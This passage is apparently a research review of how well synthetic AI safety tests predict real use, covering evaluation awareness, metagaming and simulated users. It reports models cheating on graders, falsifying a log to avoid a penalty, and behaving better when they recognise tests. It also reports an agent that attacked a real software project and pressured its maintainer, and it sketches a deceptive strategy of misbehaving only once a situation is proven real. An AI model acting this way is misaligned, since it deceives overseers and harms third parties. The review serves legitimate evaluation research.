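*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found similar problems in how five sets of safety tests ranked 26 small language models. Rankings varied substantially among three of the sets and were more stable on the other two, partly because those had shorter and simpler prompts. The paper considers a benchmark useful for decisions only if tests of the same or similar aspects of safety rank models consistently.

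### Synthetic and human-written questions

Comparisons of synthetic tests with human-written ones are more common for capabilities than for safety. The capability comparisons isolate the effect of who wrote the questions better than most safety studies do, because researchers can have a language model write new questions about the same texts. In most of these comparisons, the human-written questions also come from a test, so agreement is evidence about the effect of authorship rather than about real use.

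Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had language models write new questions about passages from 12 existing question sets, then tested 13 models on the original and new questions. The rank correlation between the model rankings on the two sets was 0.91 for multiple-choice questions combined from several writing models and 0.61 for open-ended questions.

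The correlation depended heavily on which model wrote the questions. For multiple-choice questions, it ranged from 0.25 when the small Llama 3.2 3B wrote them to 0.92 when the much larger Llama 4 Maverick did. Some models wrote questions so detailed that they became easy to answer. Nearly every model scored close to 100% on the questions that GPT-4.1 mini wrote. The rank correlation for those questions was still 0.75, but the ordinary correlation between the scores was only 0.28.

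A language model had reworded most of the human-written questions so that they made sense without the passage, and had invented most of the wrong answers for the multiple-choice version. This may have made the two sets more alike, although Majurski and Matuszek got almost the same results when they used other models for the rewording. They also generated questions from textbooks to imitate six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, and the rankings from the two tests had a correlation of 0.83.

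Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests, CondaQA (on negation) and DROP (on quantities). Language researchers who compared the two versions without being told which was which often preferred the generated items because these followed the guidelines more closely. But the generated items were usually easier. For example, o3-mini scored 72.4% on the original CondaQA questions and 83.1% on the generated ones.

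When Gill and colleagues tested five models on CondaQA, GPT-4o came last on the original questions and first on the generated ones. The published scores give a rank correlation of −0.3 between the two versions. Gill and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests cannot reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models. On DROP, however, the five models ranked in the same order on both versions. One likely reason is that their original scores were more spread out on DROP, with a range of 24 points compared with 11 on CondaQA. With only five models, neither result is strong evidence about synthetic tests in general.

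Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) found in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* that what varies between the systems also matters. They studied retrieval-augmented systems, which search a collection of documents and give the best passages to a language model that writes the answer. Two of their four datasets contained questions that people had asked a company's chatbots, so part of the study compares synthetic questions with inputs from real use.

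One experiment varied how many passages the system retrieved and kept the language model fixed. The four versions ranked mostly alike on synthetic and human questions, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.67 to 0.84 on several measures of answer quality. A second experiment kept the retrieval settings fixed and compared up to five language models. Agreement between the two rankings was much lower, and on some measures the order was partly reversed.

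The versions in the retrieval experiment differed mainly in how much text they retrieved, and more text generally gave better answers, whereas language models differ in many ways, including style. GPT-4o also wrote the synthetic questions, and van Elburg and colleagues say this may have favoured it when it answered them. They ran no significance tests because each experiment had only four or five systems. Still, the synthetic questions did worse at comparing language models, which is the more common use of a safety test.

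The most careful test of whether rankings carry over comes from library cataloguing. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) used 62,899 documents written by language models, each on a specified subject and in a specified genre. The main task was to sort them into 21 Library of Congress subject classes. Bommarito ranked 24 embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can compare documents, and repeated the ranking on passages from old books and on real catalogue records.

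| Collections compared | Spearman | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents and book passages | 0.870 | 0.61 to 0.98 |
| Synthetic documents and catalogue records | 0.765 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Book passages and catalogue records | 0.958 | 0.86 to 0.99 |

Bommarito published a rule for success before running three other versions of the task. At least three of the four versions, including the main task, had to reach a correlation of 0.6 with both real collections, with an interval that excluded zero. All four did. However, Bommarito already knew the main task's result, and the four versions share labels and documents, so they are not four independent confirmations.

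The scores themselves were much lower on other kinds of text. A simple classifier trained on the synthetic documents scored 0.88 out of 1 on other synthetic documents, 0.41 on catalogue records and 0.32 on book passages. A classifier trained on the book passages scored just 0.21 on the catalogue records, so synthetic text was not the only reason for the drop.

Bommarito also showed that a flaw in a test can raise scores with little effect on how models rank. The synthetic documents often contained the name of their own subject class, which made them easier to sort. Deleting these words lowered the average score by 3.4 points, but the rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.987 because the words had helped all the models by similar amounts.

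Few studies have compared how models rank on synthetic and human inputs for behaviour rather than capability. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) took 30 conversations in which people had sought emotional support and replayed their messages to language models. It describes the agreement between the resulting ranking and the one from synthetic conversations as moderate. The three models tested on both scored an average of 0.94 points lower with the human messages. The people had written those messages in reply to a human supporter, so the replayed conversations were not fully natural. The comparison is also limited because three models can be ranked in only six ways.

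### When the order carries over

Across these studies, rankings carry over best from one test to another when there are many models, they differ widely, and one trait accounts for most of the differences.

Rank correlations from small groups of models are unreliable. An observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.95 with ten models, and from about 0.7 to 0.86 with 100. *RSI Arena* (2026), which compared benchmark scores of ten models with human ratings, treats any correlation between −0.65 and 0.65 as possibly due to chance.

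Two studies show that results from a few models can change substantially when more are added. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between two agent safety measures across seven models, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. In Bommarito's study, the agreement between sorting by subject and sorting by genre rose from 0.45 with the first nine models to 0.815 with all 24.

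The spread matters because small errors can easily reorder models that are close together. If the errors in two tests are independent and equally large, the expected correlation between the scores is:

r = S² / (S² + E²)

The correlation between two tests depends on how much the models differ, as well as on how accurate the tests are. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and each test's errors have a standard deviation of 5, the correlation is 0.80. Among models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 3, it falls to 0.26, although the tests are just as accurate. When Bommarito left out the three weakest models, his lowest correlation with a real collection also fell, from 0.765 to 0.655, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.93.

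Safety scores often have little spread because many models score close to the maximum. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found that 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on a set of 1,000 prompts from Anthropic. If one model fails on ten of these prompts and another on seven, the difference is smaller than chance would typically produce. Spagliardi and colleagues use item response theory to separate such models by which prompts they fail as well as how many, but the estimates still depend on a few failures.

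Scores near a test's maximum can also hide real differences between models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, Deniz and colleagues found that the smallest model responded safely to 93.8% of their new prompts and the largest to 85.5%, a gap of 8.3 points. On the established tests, the gap was 1.1 points.

When one trait accounts for most of the variation between models, the mix of test items has less effect on how the models rank. This is probably why agreement was good for retrieval settings and for the seven refusal tests, but poor for sets that combined several kinds of safety. However, that trait may be general capability, in which case two tests can agree well on the ranking without either of them measuring safety.

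A high correlation describes a whole group of models and may not apply to the one someone wants to release. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tested how well models marked synthetic and human-graded mathematical proofs, and found a correlation of 0.89 between their results on the two sets. Most models did slightly better on the synthetic proofs, but one, DeepSeek V4 Flash, did significantly worse.

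A wide spread among the models tested also makes a synthetic test look more useful than it is for many decisions. Developers usually have to choose between two recent versions that differ by a few points, and they rarely need to check whether a current model is safer than one from three years ago. A correlation across 50 very different models is little help in choosing between two similar ones. Evaluators could report how often a synthetic test and real use agree on pairs of models that score within a few points of each other.

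## Whether models behave differently because they recognise a test

A synthetic test can also put models in the wrong order because some of them recognise it as a test. Any effect of that suspicion on behaviour is largely absent in real use. In a simplified form, the resulting gap is:

gap = (r_test − r_real) × (s_aware − s_unaware)

Here r_test and r_real are the shares of test inputs and real inputs that the model classifies as tests. The other two terms are its rates of safe responses to inputs it does and does not classify as tests. Suppose a model classifies 99% of test inputs and 5% of real ones as tests, and responds safely to 95% of the inputs it classifies as tests and 70% of the rest. It will respond safely 94.75% of the time on the test and 71.25% of the time in real use, a gap of 23.5 percentage points. If the classification has no effect on its behaviour, the gap is zero, however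 many tests it recognises. The formula assumes that test and real inputs are otherwise equally hard.

Researchers have measured how often models recognise tests much better than they have measured what recognition does to behaviour.

### Detecting a test, saying so and acting on it

"Evaluation awareness" can mean that a model can tell tests from real use when asked, that its reasoning mentions that it may be in a test, or that it behaves differently because it suspects one. A model that can detect tests may not consider whether it is in one unless asked, and it may act on a suspicion without mentioning it.

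A model's actions sometimes reveal that it has recognised a test. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. In a safety test, however, a model may behave well because it recognises the test, and this looks the same as the behaviour of a model that tends to behave well anyway.

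Williams and colleagues measured detection and stated awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. To measure detection, they had separate copies of the model classify complete transcripts as tests or real traffic. To measure stated awareness, they used a monitor to search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another monitor looked for reasoning about the oversight process.

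| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Says it is in an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing unintended goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
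| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (question answering) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

Much of the difference in the first column comes from format, so it is weaker evidence that models recognise tests than it appears. The classifier relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. A system that could only recognise competition mathematics would also have separated AIME from ordinary chat. The figures therefore don't show whether GPT-5.2 would recognise a synthetic request that resembled a real one in topic and style.

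The close match between real and replayed conversations is unsurprising, because only the last response in a replay is regenerated. The match still shows that regenerating this response added no obvious clue that the conversation was a test.

Detection and stated awareness also measure different things. The classifying copies saw the whole transcript and were asked directly whether it came from a test, while the model that produced the transcript was not asked. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat unprompted statements as a lower bound on awareness and detection on request as something closer to an upper bound. For GPT-5.2 in the scheming tests, this gives a range of about 27% to almost 100%.

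### Reasoning about graders and monitors

The last column of the table covers metagaming, which is broader than suspecting a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) uses the term for reasoning about rewards, graders or monitors that are not part of the scenario itself. A model that follows an instruction because a monitor might catch a violation is metagaming, whether it believes it is in training, a test or real use. A model can also be wrong about what the grader rewards. For example, it may correctly identify an alignment test but conclude that the grader rewards following every instruction, including the dangerous ones.

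During part of the training of o3, an older OpenAI model, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model said that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This part of the training aimed to improve capabilities, came before any safety training and included no alignment tasks. Metagaming rose on capability tests too. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in one environment metagaming became steadily more common while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

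More reasoning about oversight did not make the model behave better, and in many of the alignment environments its misbehaviour increased or stayed at a similarly high rate. A high rate of test awareness therefore does not by itself show that a test makes a model look safer than it is.

How often a model mentions a test also depends on the stated consequences of its score. In one environment, the prompt told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. The model mentioned the evaluation more often as training went on. In a second version, where scoring below the threshold would block deployment, these mentions did not become more common.

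The released o3 metagamed and misbehaved less than the earlier version in one environment and more in another. In the environment where the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the environment with the deployment threshold, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the improvement on the log task came from better motives or from the model learning not to mention the grader.

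A model's failure to mention a test in its reasoning is weak evidence that it has not noticed one. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* examined open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, in scenarios that give an agent the chance to act against its employer. Most of the models almost never mentioned a test, so the researchers looked for awareness in the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text.

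Anthropic uses a similar approach for its own models. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scores the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects awareness to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

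cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how awareness changed those choices, either in direction or in size. A model that suspects a test may refuse a request because it expects a grader to disapprove, or comply because it thinks nothing real is at stake. In the formula, s_aware − s_unaware can be positive or negative. cheema distinguishes awareness from "evaluation invariance", which means behaving the same whether or not the model believes it is in a test. (This is a property of a model, unlike measurement invariance, which is a property of test items.) A model with perfect evaluation invariance could recognise every test without distorting any result.

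### Changing what the model believes

Researchers can't measure the effect of awareness just by comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, because the crudest scenarios probably provoke both the remark and unusual behaviour. Some recent models also leave few runs without such a remark to use for comparison. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

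An experiment that changes the model's belief about whether it is being tested is more informative. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher from a study of scheming describes removing references to an evaluation from a model's reasoning. Covert behaviour increased, so the model had apparently behaved better partly because it recognised the test. The size of the effect is less certain, because a model may react oddly to edited reasoning.

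A simpler method is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried this in an environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
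| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The same sentence doubled the difference between two successive models, from 23 percentage points to 46. A developer who tested both models in an environment that was obviously a test would therefore overestimate how much the new version had improved.

peralice also tried an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws, and Fable 5.2 cheated on it. On a larger set of environments built to tempt models, it had cheated only about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model, Opus 5.5. peralice suspects that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does when the trap is less recognisable. But this was a couple of days' work, with one environment for the added sentence and one task for the control, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

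A model's behaviour can depend more on what it thinks a test is for than on whether it recognises the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* studied the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on a set of safety prompts called FORTRESS. The reasoning sometimes described a prompt as a test of the model's ability to follow instructions, and sometimes as a test of its boundaries. The model complied more often when it described a test of ability, by 24 to 46 percentage points depending on the experimental condition. This is a correlation, and a model already inclined to comply may describe the test in whatever way fits. Still, an evaluator who counted both descriptions simply as "awareness" would have combined two groups of responses that differ greatly in safety.

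### Agents in tests and in real work

How models interpret a test's purpose may also explain why the six models studied by Hsu and Arnesen behaved worse in tests than in real work. The models acted as agents on long tasks with a possible safety problem, such as a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, and the researchers measured how often the models responded correctly. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing.

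Telling the agents only that they were being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling them the objective substantially changed their success rates, which rose if the stated objective was correct and fell if it was incorrect. For example, an agent that thinks a locked file is a test of persistence may try to get around the lock, even if it would have asked permission in a real project.

The size of the gap depends on how comparable the situations were. Hsu and Arnesen compared the evaluation with production decisions "that test a comparable distinction", presumably such as whether a restriction applies to what the agent is about to do. This comparison is much looser than a matched pair, because two situations can involve the same distinction and still differ in authorship, selection and environment.

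Difficulty alone could produce such a gap. Suppose agents respect 95% of clear restrictions and 70% of ambiguous ones, in tests and real work alike. If 80% of the restrictions in the test are ambiguous but only 20% of those in real work are, the agents will respect 75% of restrictions in the test and 90% in real work, even though recognising the test has no effect on their behaviour. The pattern across models is some evidence against this explanation, because harder items alone would not obviously have their largest effect on the models that misjudge the objective. But there are only six models, and the less capable ones may simply have been worse at both guessing the objective and handling difficult cases.

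The experiment with stated objectives avoids this problem, since it changed only what the agents were told about the same evaluation. It shows that beliefs about the objective can change behaviour, but not how much of the gap they account for. Naming an objective also gives the agent useful information. For example, telling an agent that a test is about respecting restrictions also reminds it to respect them. Evaluators could separate the effect of the reminder from that of knowing about the test by giving other agents the same reminder as an ordinary user instruction, with no mention of a test. If those agents improved just as much, the reminder would explain the result better than test awareness does.

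The bare statement had no effect, which could mean either that being evaluated doesn't change how the agents behave or that they already assumed they were being evaluated. This is compatible with the large effect that peralice's sentence had on Fable 5.2, because that sentence also hinted at the objective by mentioning that the benchmark measured behaviour.

Hsu and Arnesen's gap is in the opposite direction from the usual worry that models behave better when they think they are being watched. A model may become more careful if it correctly identifies a safety test, or more reckless if it mistakes the test for one of skill. An evaluator therefore cannot correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

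### An attack on a real target

A July 2026 test at AISI was unusual because the model's targets turned out to be real. AISI explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had given agents internet access during a test of hacking ability, to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a few runs, agents used that access to act against real systems. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

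In October 2026, AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* tested whether the model attacked because it thought everything around it was part of the exercise. The researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. When they asked the model about the attack separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

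The model could therefore recognise the harm, but this did not stop the attack. This counts against the view that misbehaviour in a test is only role-play and would disappear if the stakes were real. But the replays don't settle the matter, because the model may not have believed what it was told. A test's author can also write "this person is real", so a model that has seen many tests has reason to doubt it.

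Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and said more often that they were in a test. They may have become safer, or better at recognising a scenario that calls for good behaviour. Either change would lower the attack rate, so the replays alone cannot show how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

### Making tests more realistic

If recognition distorts scores, one remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. Evaluators can make the environment more realistic, by copying a real product's system prompt, tools and files, or they can make the task more realistic, by choosing a request that a user might plausibly make. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was. A perfect copy of a company's email system may therefore help little if it contains a request nobody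 would make. The same study eliminated awareness, even in capable models, by removing system prompt instructions that asked the model to think about its own thinking.

Ahlqvist and colleagues put the tested model inside a real coding agent and developed a method called critique refinement to improve what the auditor says and does. Before acting, the auditor proposes an action, and a copy of the tested model explains how to make it look more like real use. The auditor revises the action, and another copy chooses the more realistic of the two versions. In the main experiment, the auditor started each turn with four proposals, refined each one twice and kept the winner of a knockout contest.

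The table gives realism win rates, the share of pairs in which a copy of the tested model rated the audit more realistic than a transcript from real use.

| Tested model | Ordinary audits | With critique refinement | Ordinary coding audits | Inside a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
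| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone, but even critique refinement left every model far below the 50% expected if the transcripts were indistinguishable. Critique refinement also made the auditor stray further from the behaviour it was supposed to probe, especially when GPT-5.5 supplied the feedback. GPT-5.5 took the purpose of the audit into account in only about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. An audit can become more realistic by turning into an ordinary conversation, but it then no longer tests for any particular behaviour.

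More realistic audits also changed how much misbehaviour the models showed. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. These changes may reflect differences in what the audits tested as much as any drop in the models' awareness of being tested, because greater realism replaced some test items with different ones. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, after it found clear evidence of wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and had nobody else to turn to. The realistic audits never combined these conditions. Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests when the auditor made them openly, but often complied when the auditor hid them in routine work.

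### Continuing real sessions

Another approach starts from something real and adds only a small synthetic part. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took coding sessions from SWE-Chat, a public collection of people's work with coding agents. A language model chose a natural point at which to cut each session. An auditor then wrote the user's next messages and the tools' replies, steering towards one of three situations:

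- The agent's password fails, but a colleague's valid one sits in a nearby file.
- The agent needs to edit a file that is locked.
- The user only asks questions, and the agent should not change anything.

The auditor had at most three exchanges with the tested model, and the judges scored only what happened after the cut. Combining 100 sessions, three situations and three models gave 900 audits.

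To check realism, Lim and Neo had a judge compare 90 of the audits with other real sessions. The judge preferred the audits 42% of the time and the original, entirely real sessions 43% of the time, so adding the synthetic part made almost no difference. It preferred audits that an auditor had invented from scratch only 29% of the time. The tested models also rarely expressed suspicion. None of the 900 audits contained a definite statement that it was a test, and five contained signs of doubt, compared with one in 100 real sessions. In one of the five, Kimi K3 suggested that the locked file might be a "test/sandbox mechanism".

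The 90 audits continued only ten sessions, so the comparison is weaker than it appears. The judge also saw the real opening together with the synthetic ending. About 92% of the variation in win rates was between sessions, so the judge's choices may have depended mainly on the opening and little on the part that Lim and Neo added. The original sessions came from Claude Code, so the tested models (Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro) each had to continue work that another agent had begun.

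Williams and colleagues used a stricter comparison for replays of coding work by OpenAI's staff. They gave a judge one real opening with two endings, one real and one with simulated tools, and the judge had to pick the real one. At first, it wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. The researchers then supplied the model simulating the tools with the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They had refined the simulator's instructions against this judge over eight rounds, though they also strengthened the judge during that process. A different judge might still find clues that this one missed.

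### Whether anyone can confirm that a test is realistic

All these measures of realism need examples of real use for comparison. But evaluators most want realistic tests for situations they cannot observe, either because the developer keeps the data private or because the situation has not yet happened. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared their audits with 20 conversations from WildChat and 20 coding sessions from research fellows. Neither set could show what a real attempt at sabotage inside an AI company would look like.

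Lim and Neo used public data, so they needed no access to a developer's records, and other researchers can repeat their method on new models. But public sessions cover only the kinds of work that people are willing to share. Developers can track the gap between evaluations and production directly, as OpenAI has begun to do. Even that comparison covers only situations that have already arisen often enough to measure.

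A low realism score, meaning that a judge can reliably pick out the tests, shows that there is something to recognise. A high score is less informative, because the tested model may still notice something the judge overlooked. Some differences are also impossible to remove. An evaluator can't give a model control of a real power grid to see whether the model would misuse it, so a test of that behaviour will always differ from real use in at least one respect.

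A deceptive model could exploit differences between tests and real use without recognising any test, by assuming that every situation is a test and misbehaving only when it finds proof that the situation is real. Making tests more realistic would not expose this strategy, because the model already behaves well whenever it is in doubt. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) instead proposes making real use look more like a test, so that a model can never be sure its actions have consequences. This might restrain a deceptive model, but it could do harm if models that suspect a test become more reckless, as some of OpenAI's agents apparently did when they misjudged the test's objective. There is little sign so far of models waiting for proof that a situation is real. When Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked samples of real traffic, they confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of ChatGPT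 responses and 0.01% of internal coding conversations, and none of these showed awareness of being in real use. These figures would not include reasoning that a model left unstated.

Evaluators can also measure how much recognition matters instead of trying to hide the test, as cheema asks Anthropic to do. They would run the same items while varying whether the model believes it is being tested, and report how much its behaviour changes. If it barely changed, imperfect realism would matter much less. This needs no deployment data, but it is easier to make a model believe it is in a test than to be sure it believes the situation is real. One added sentence can do the first, while AISI's replays suggest that the second is hard.

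## Simulated users compared with real people

A model may behave differently when its user is another language model rather than a real person, even if it never recognises that it is being tested. An evaluator gives the simulating model a role, a goal and some facts, for example that it is a customer who wants to exchange a keyboard. The simulating model reads the whole conversation so far before writing each message.

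After the opening message, every input depends partly on the tested model's replies. Two models tested with the same simulated user therefore receive different inputs, and a matched pair of prompts covers only the start of the conversation. After that, the simulated user has to respond to the model's replies as a person would.

Differences in these reactions can reverse a ranking. Suppose real and simulated users open with the same harmful request, but after a refusal, 60% of real users rephrase it and try once more, compared with 10% of simulated users.

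| Model | Complies with the first request | Complies with the rephrased request | Fails with simulated users | Fails with real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5% | 20% | 6.9% | 16.4% |
| D | 10% | 5% | 10.5% | 12.7% |

Model C's failure rate with real users, for example, is 5% + (95% × 60% × 20%), or 16.4%. Model C is less safe in use despite looking safer in the test, even though the opening messages were identical.

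### Customer service tasks

Most comparisons of simulated users with people measure task success, and the best-known ones use τ-bench, which tests customer service agents. The agent can look up and change records in the database of an invented shop or airline, and it succeeds if it leaves the database in the correct state and gives the customer the information they asked for. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the simulated customer cannot decline the goal, whereas a real one may lose interest.

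Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first tested whether an agent's success rate depends on which model plays the customer. They kept GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the agent on all 115 retail tasks. It succeeded on 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. They could not tell whether the success rate was higher with Sonnet 4.5 because that model was more capable or because it had seen the tasks in training.

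The researchers then replaced the simulated customer with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who chatted with the same agent about 18 of the tasks. They had chosen these tasks by running each one five times with GPT-4o as the customer and picking three at each success rate from 0% to 100%. The agent's average success rate was therefore 50% with simulated customers, and it was 45.2% with American participants.

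These averages are similar, but the errors were larger within some groups of tasks. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans. The average error, ignoring direction, was 15.1 percentage points.

Errors in opposite directions fit non-uniform DIF, in which the gap between two versions of an item changes with the trait level. Suppose human customers are so varied that a task's discrimination falls from 2 with simulated customers to 0.5 with people, while its difficulty stays at 1. An agent with a trait level of 0 then succeeds 12% of the time with simulated customers and 38% with people, while an agent with a trait level of 2 succeeds 88% and 62% of the time. The simulated customers make the weaker agent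 look worse than it is and the stronger one look better, so no single correction works for both. The same pattern appears when one agent faces a hard task and an easy one. But Seshadri and colleagues tested only one agent, so the errors they found could also come from each task's difficulty shifting by a different amount. Running several agents of different strengths on the same tasks would show which explanation is right.

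The way the researchers chose the tasks may also explain part of the pattern. An agent whose true success rate on a task is 15% has a 44% chance of failing all five runs. Tasks chosen because they scored 0% would tend to score higher on a rerun, even with the same simulated customer. This selection effect explains less of the fall from 60% to 39%.

Invariance also failed between groups of people who speak different English dialects. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The simulated customer's average error was 11.7 points for the White speakers and 20.3 for the Black speakers. Among participants aged 18 to 34, its error was 18.9 points for both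 Indians and speakers of African American Vernacular English. A single simulated score cannot be right for groups whose real success rates differ this much. Because each American group shared both a race and a dialect, the study cannot show that dialect alone caused the difference.

Conversations with people also failed for different reasons than those with simulated customers. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. They blamed the user alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. The simulated test therefore depends more on an agent's ability to carry out clear requests and less on its ability to handle confused or incomplete ones. However, the human participants were following written instructions, and misreading an instruction counts as a user error. Real customers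 know what they want, so role-play by people differs from real use too.

### Sounding human and giving the right result

In a larger comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer on all 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The simulated customers were wordier, more polite and more uniform than people. For example, 29.0% of people's messages were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers also tended to give all the details at once and to try another approach when something went wrong, whereas people complained.

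The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often when most general-purpose models simulated the user, up to 77.8% of the time, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode".

Yet a simulated customer can sound unlike a person and still give roughly the right success rates. GPT-4o's communication style scored only 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people, while different groups of people scored 87.4 against one another. But the agent's success rates with GPT-4o differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points across levels of difficulty, compared with 8.1 points between different groups of people. This result is less exposed to the selection problem in Seshadri and colleagues' study, because Zhou and colleagues defined a task's difficulty by its average across all the simulators.

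The simulating models also rated the agent after each conversation, as the human participants did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by 55% of the rating scale, but gave slightly lower ratings for task completion. τ-bench's automatic scores also differed from people's judgments. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations it scored as failures to be successes, and 33% of those it scored as successes to be failures or only partial successes. A benchmark with perfectly realistic simulated customers could therefore still be wrong about whether an agent had helped them.

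Zhou and colleagues still defend simulated users for quick, repeatable experiments and for broad comparisons of models. They recommend running many tasks with simulators and then having people do a smaller set that covers each domain and both easy and hard tasks. Developers should then report whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions stay the same. They also argue that any claim about real users needs its own check with people.

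None of these τ-bench results shows whether a simulated user would lead a model into the same harmful behaviour as a real one, because they measure success at tasks such as exchanging a keyboard, where failure usually does no serious harm.

### Medical decisions

A study of medical advice is closer to safety, because a wrong decision about whether to call an ambulance can be fatal. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on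 the right level of care for each.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models. Separately, they had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations with the models. They told GPT-4o that it had no medical knowledge and should use everyday language.

| Who dealt with the scenario | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
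| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

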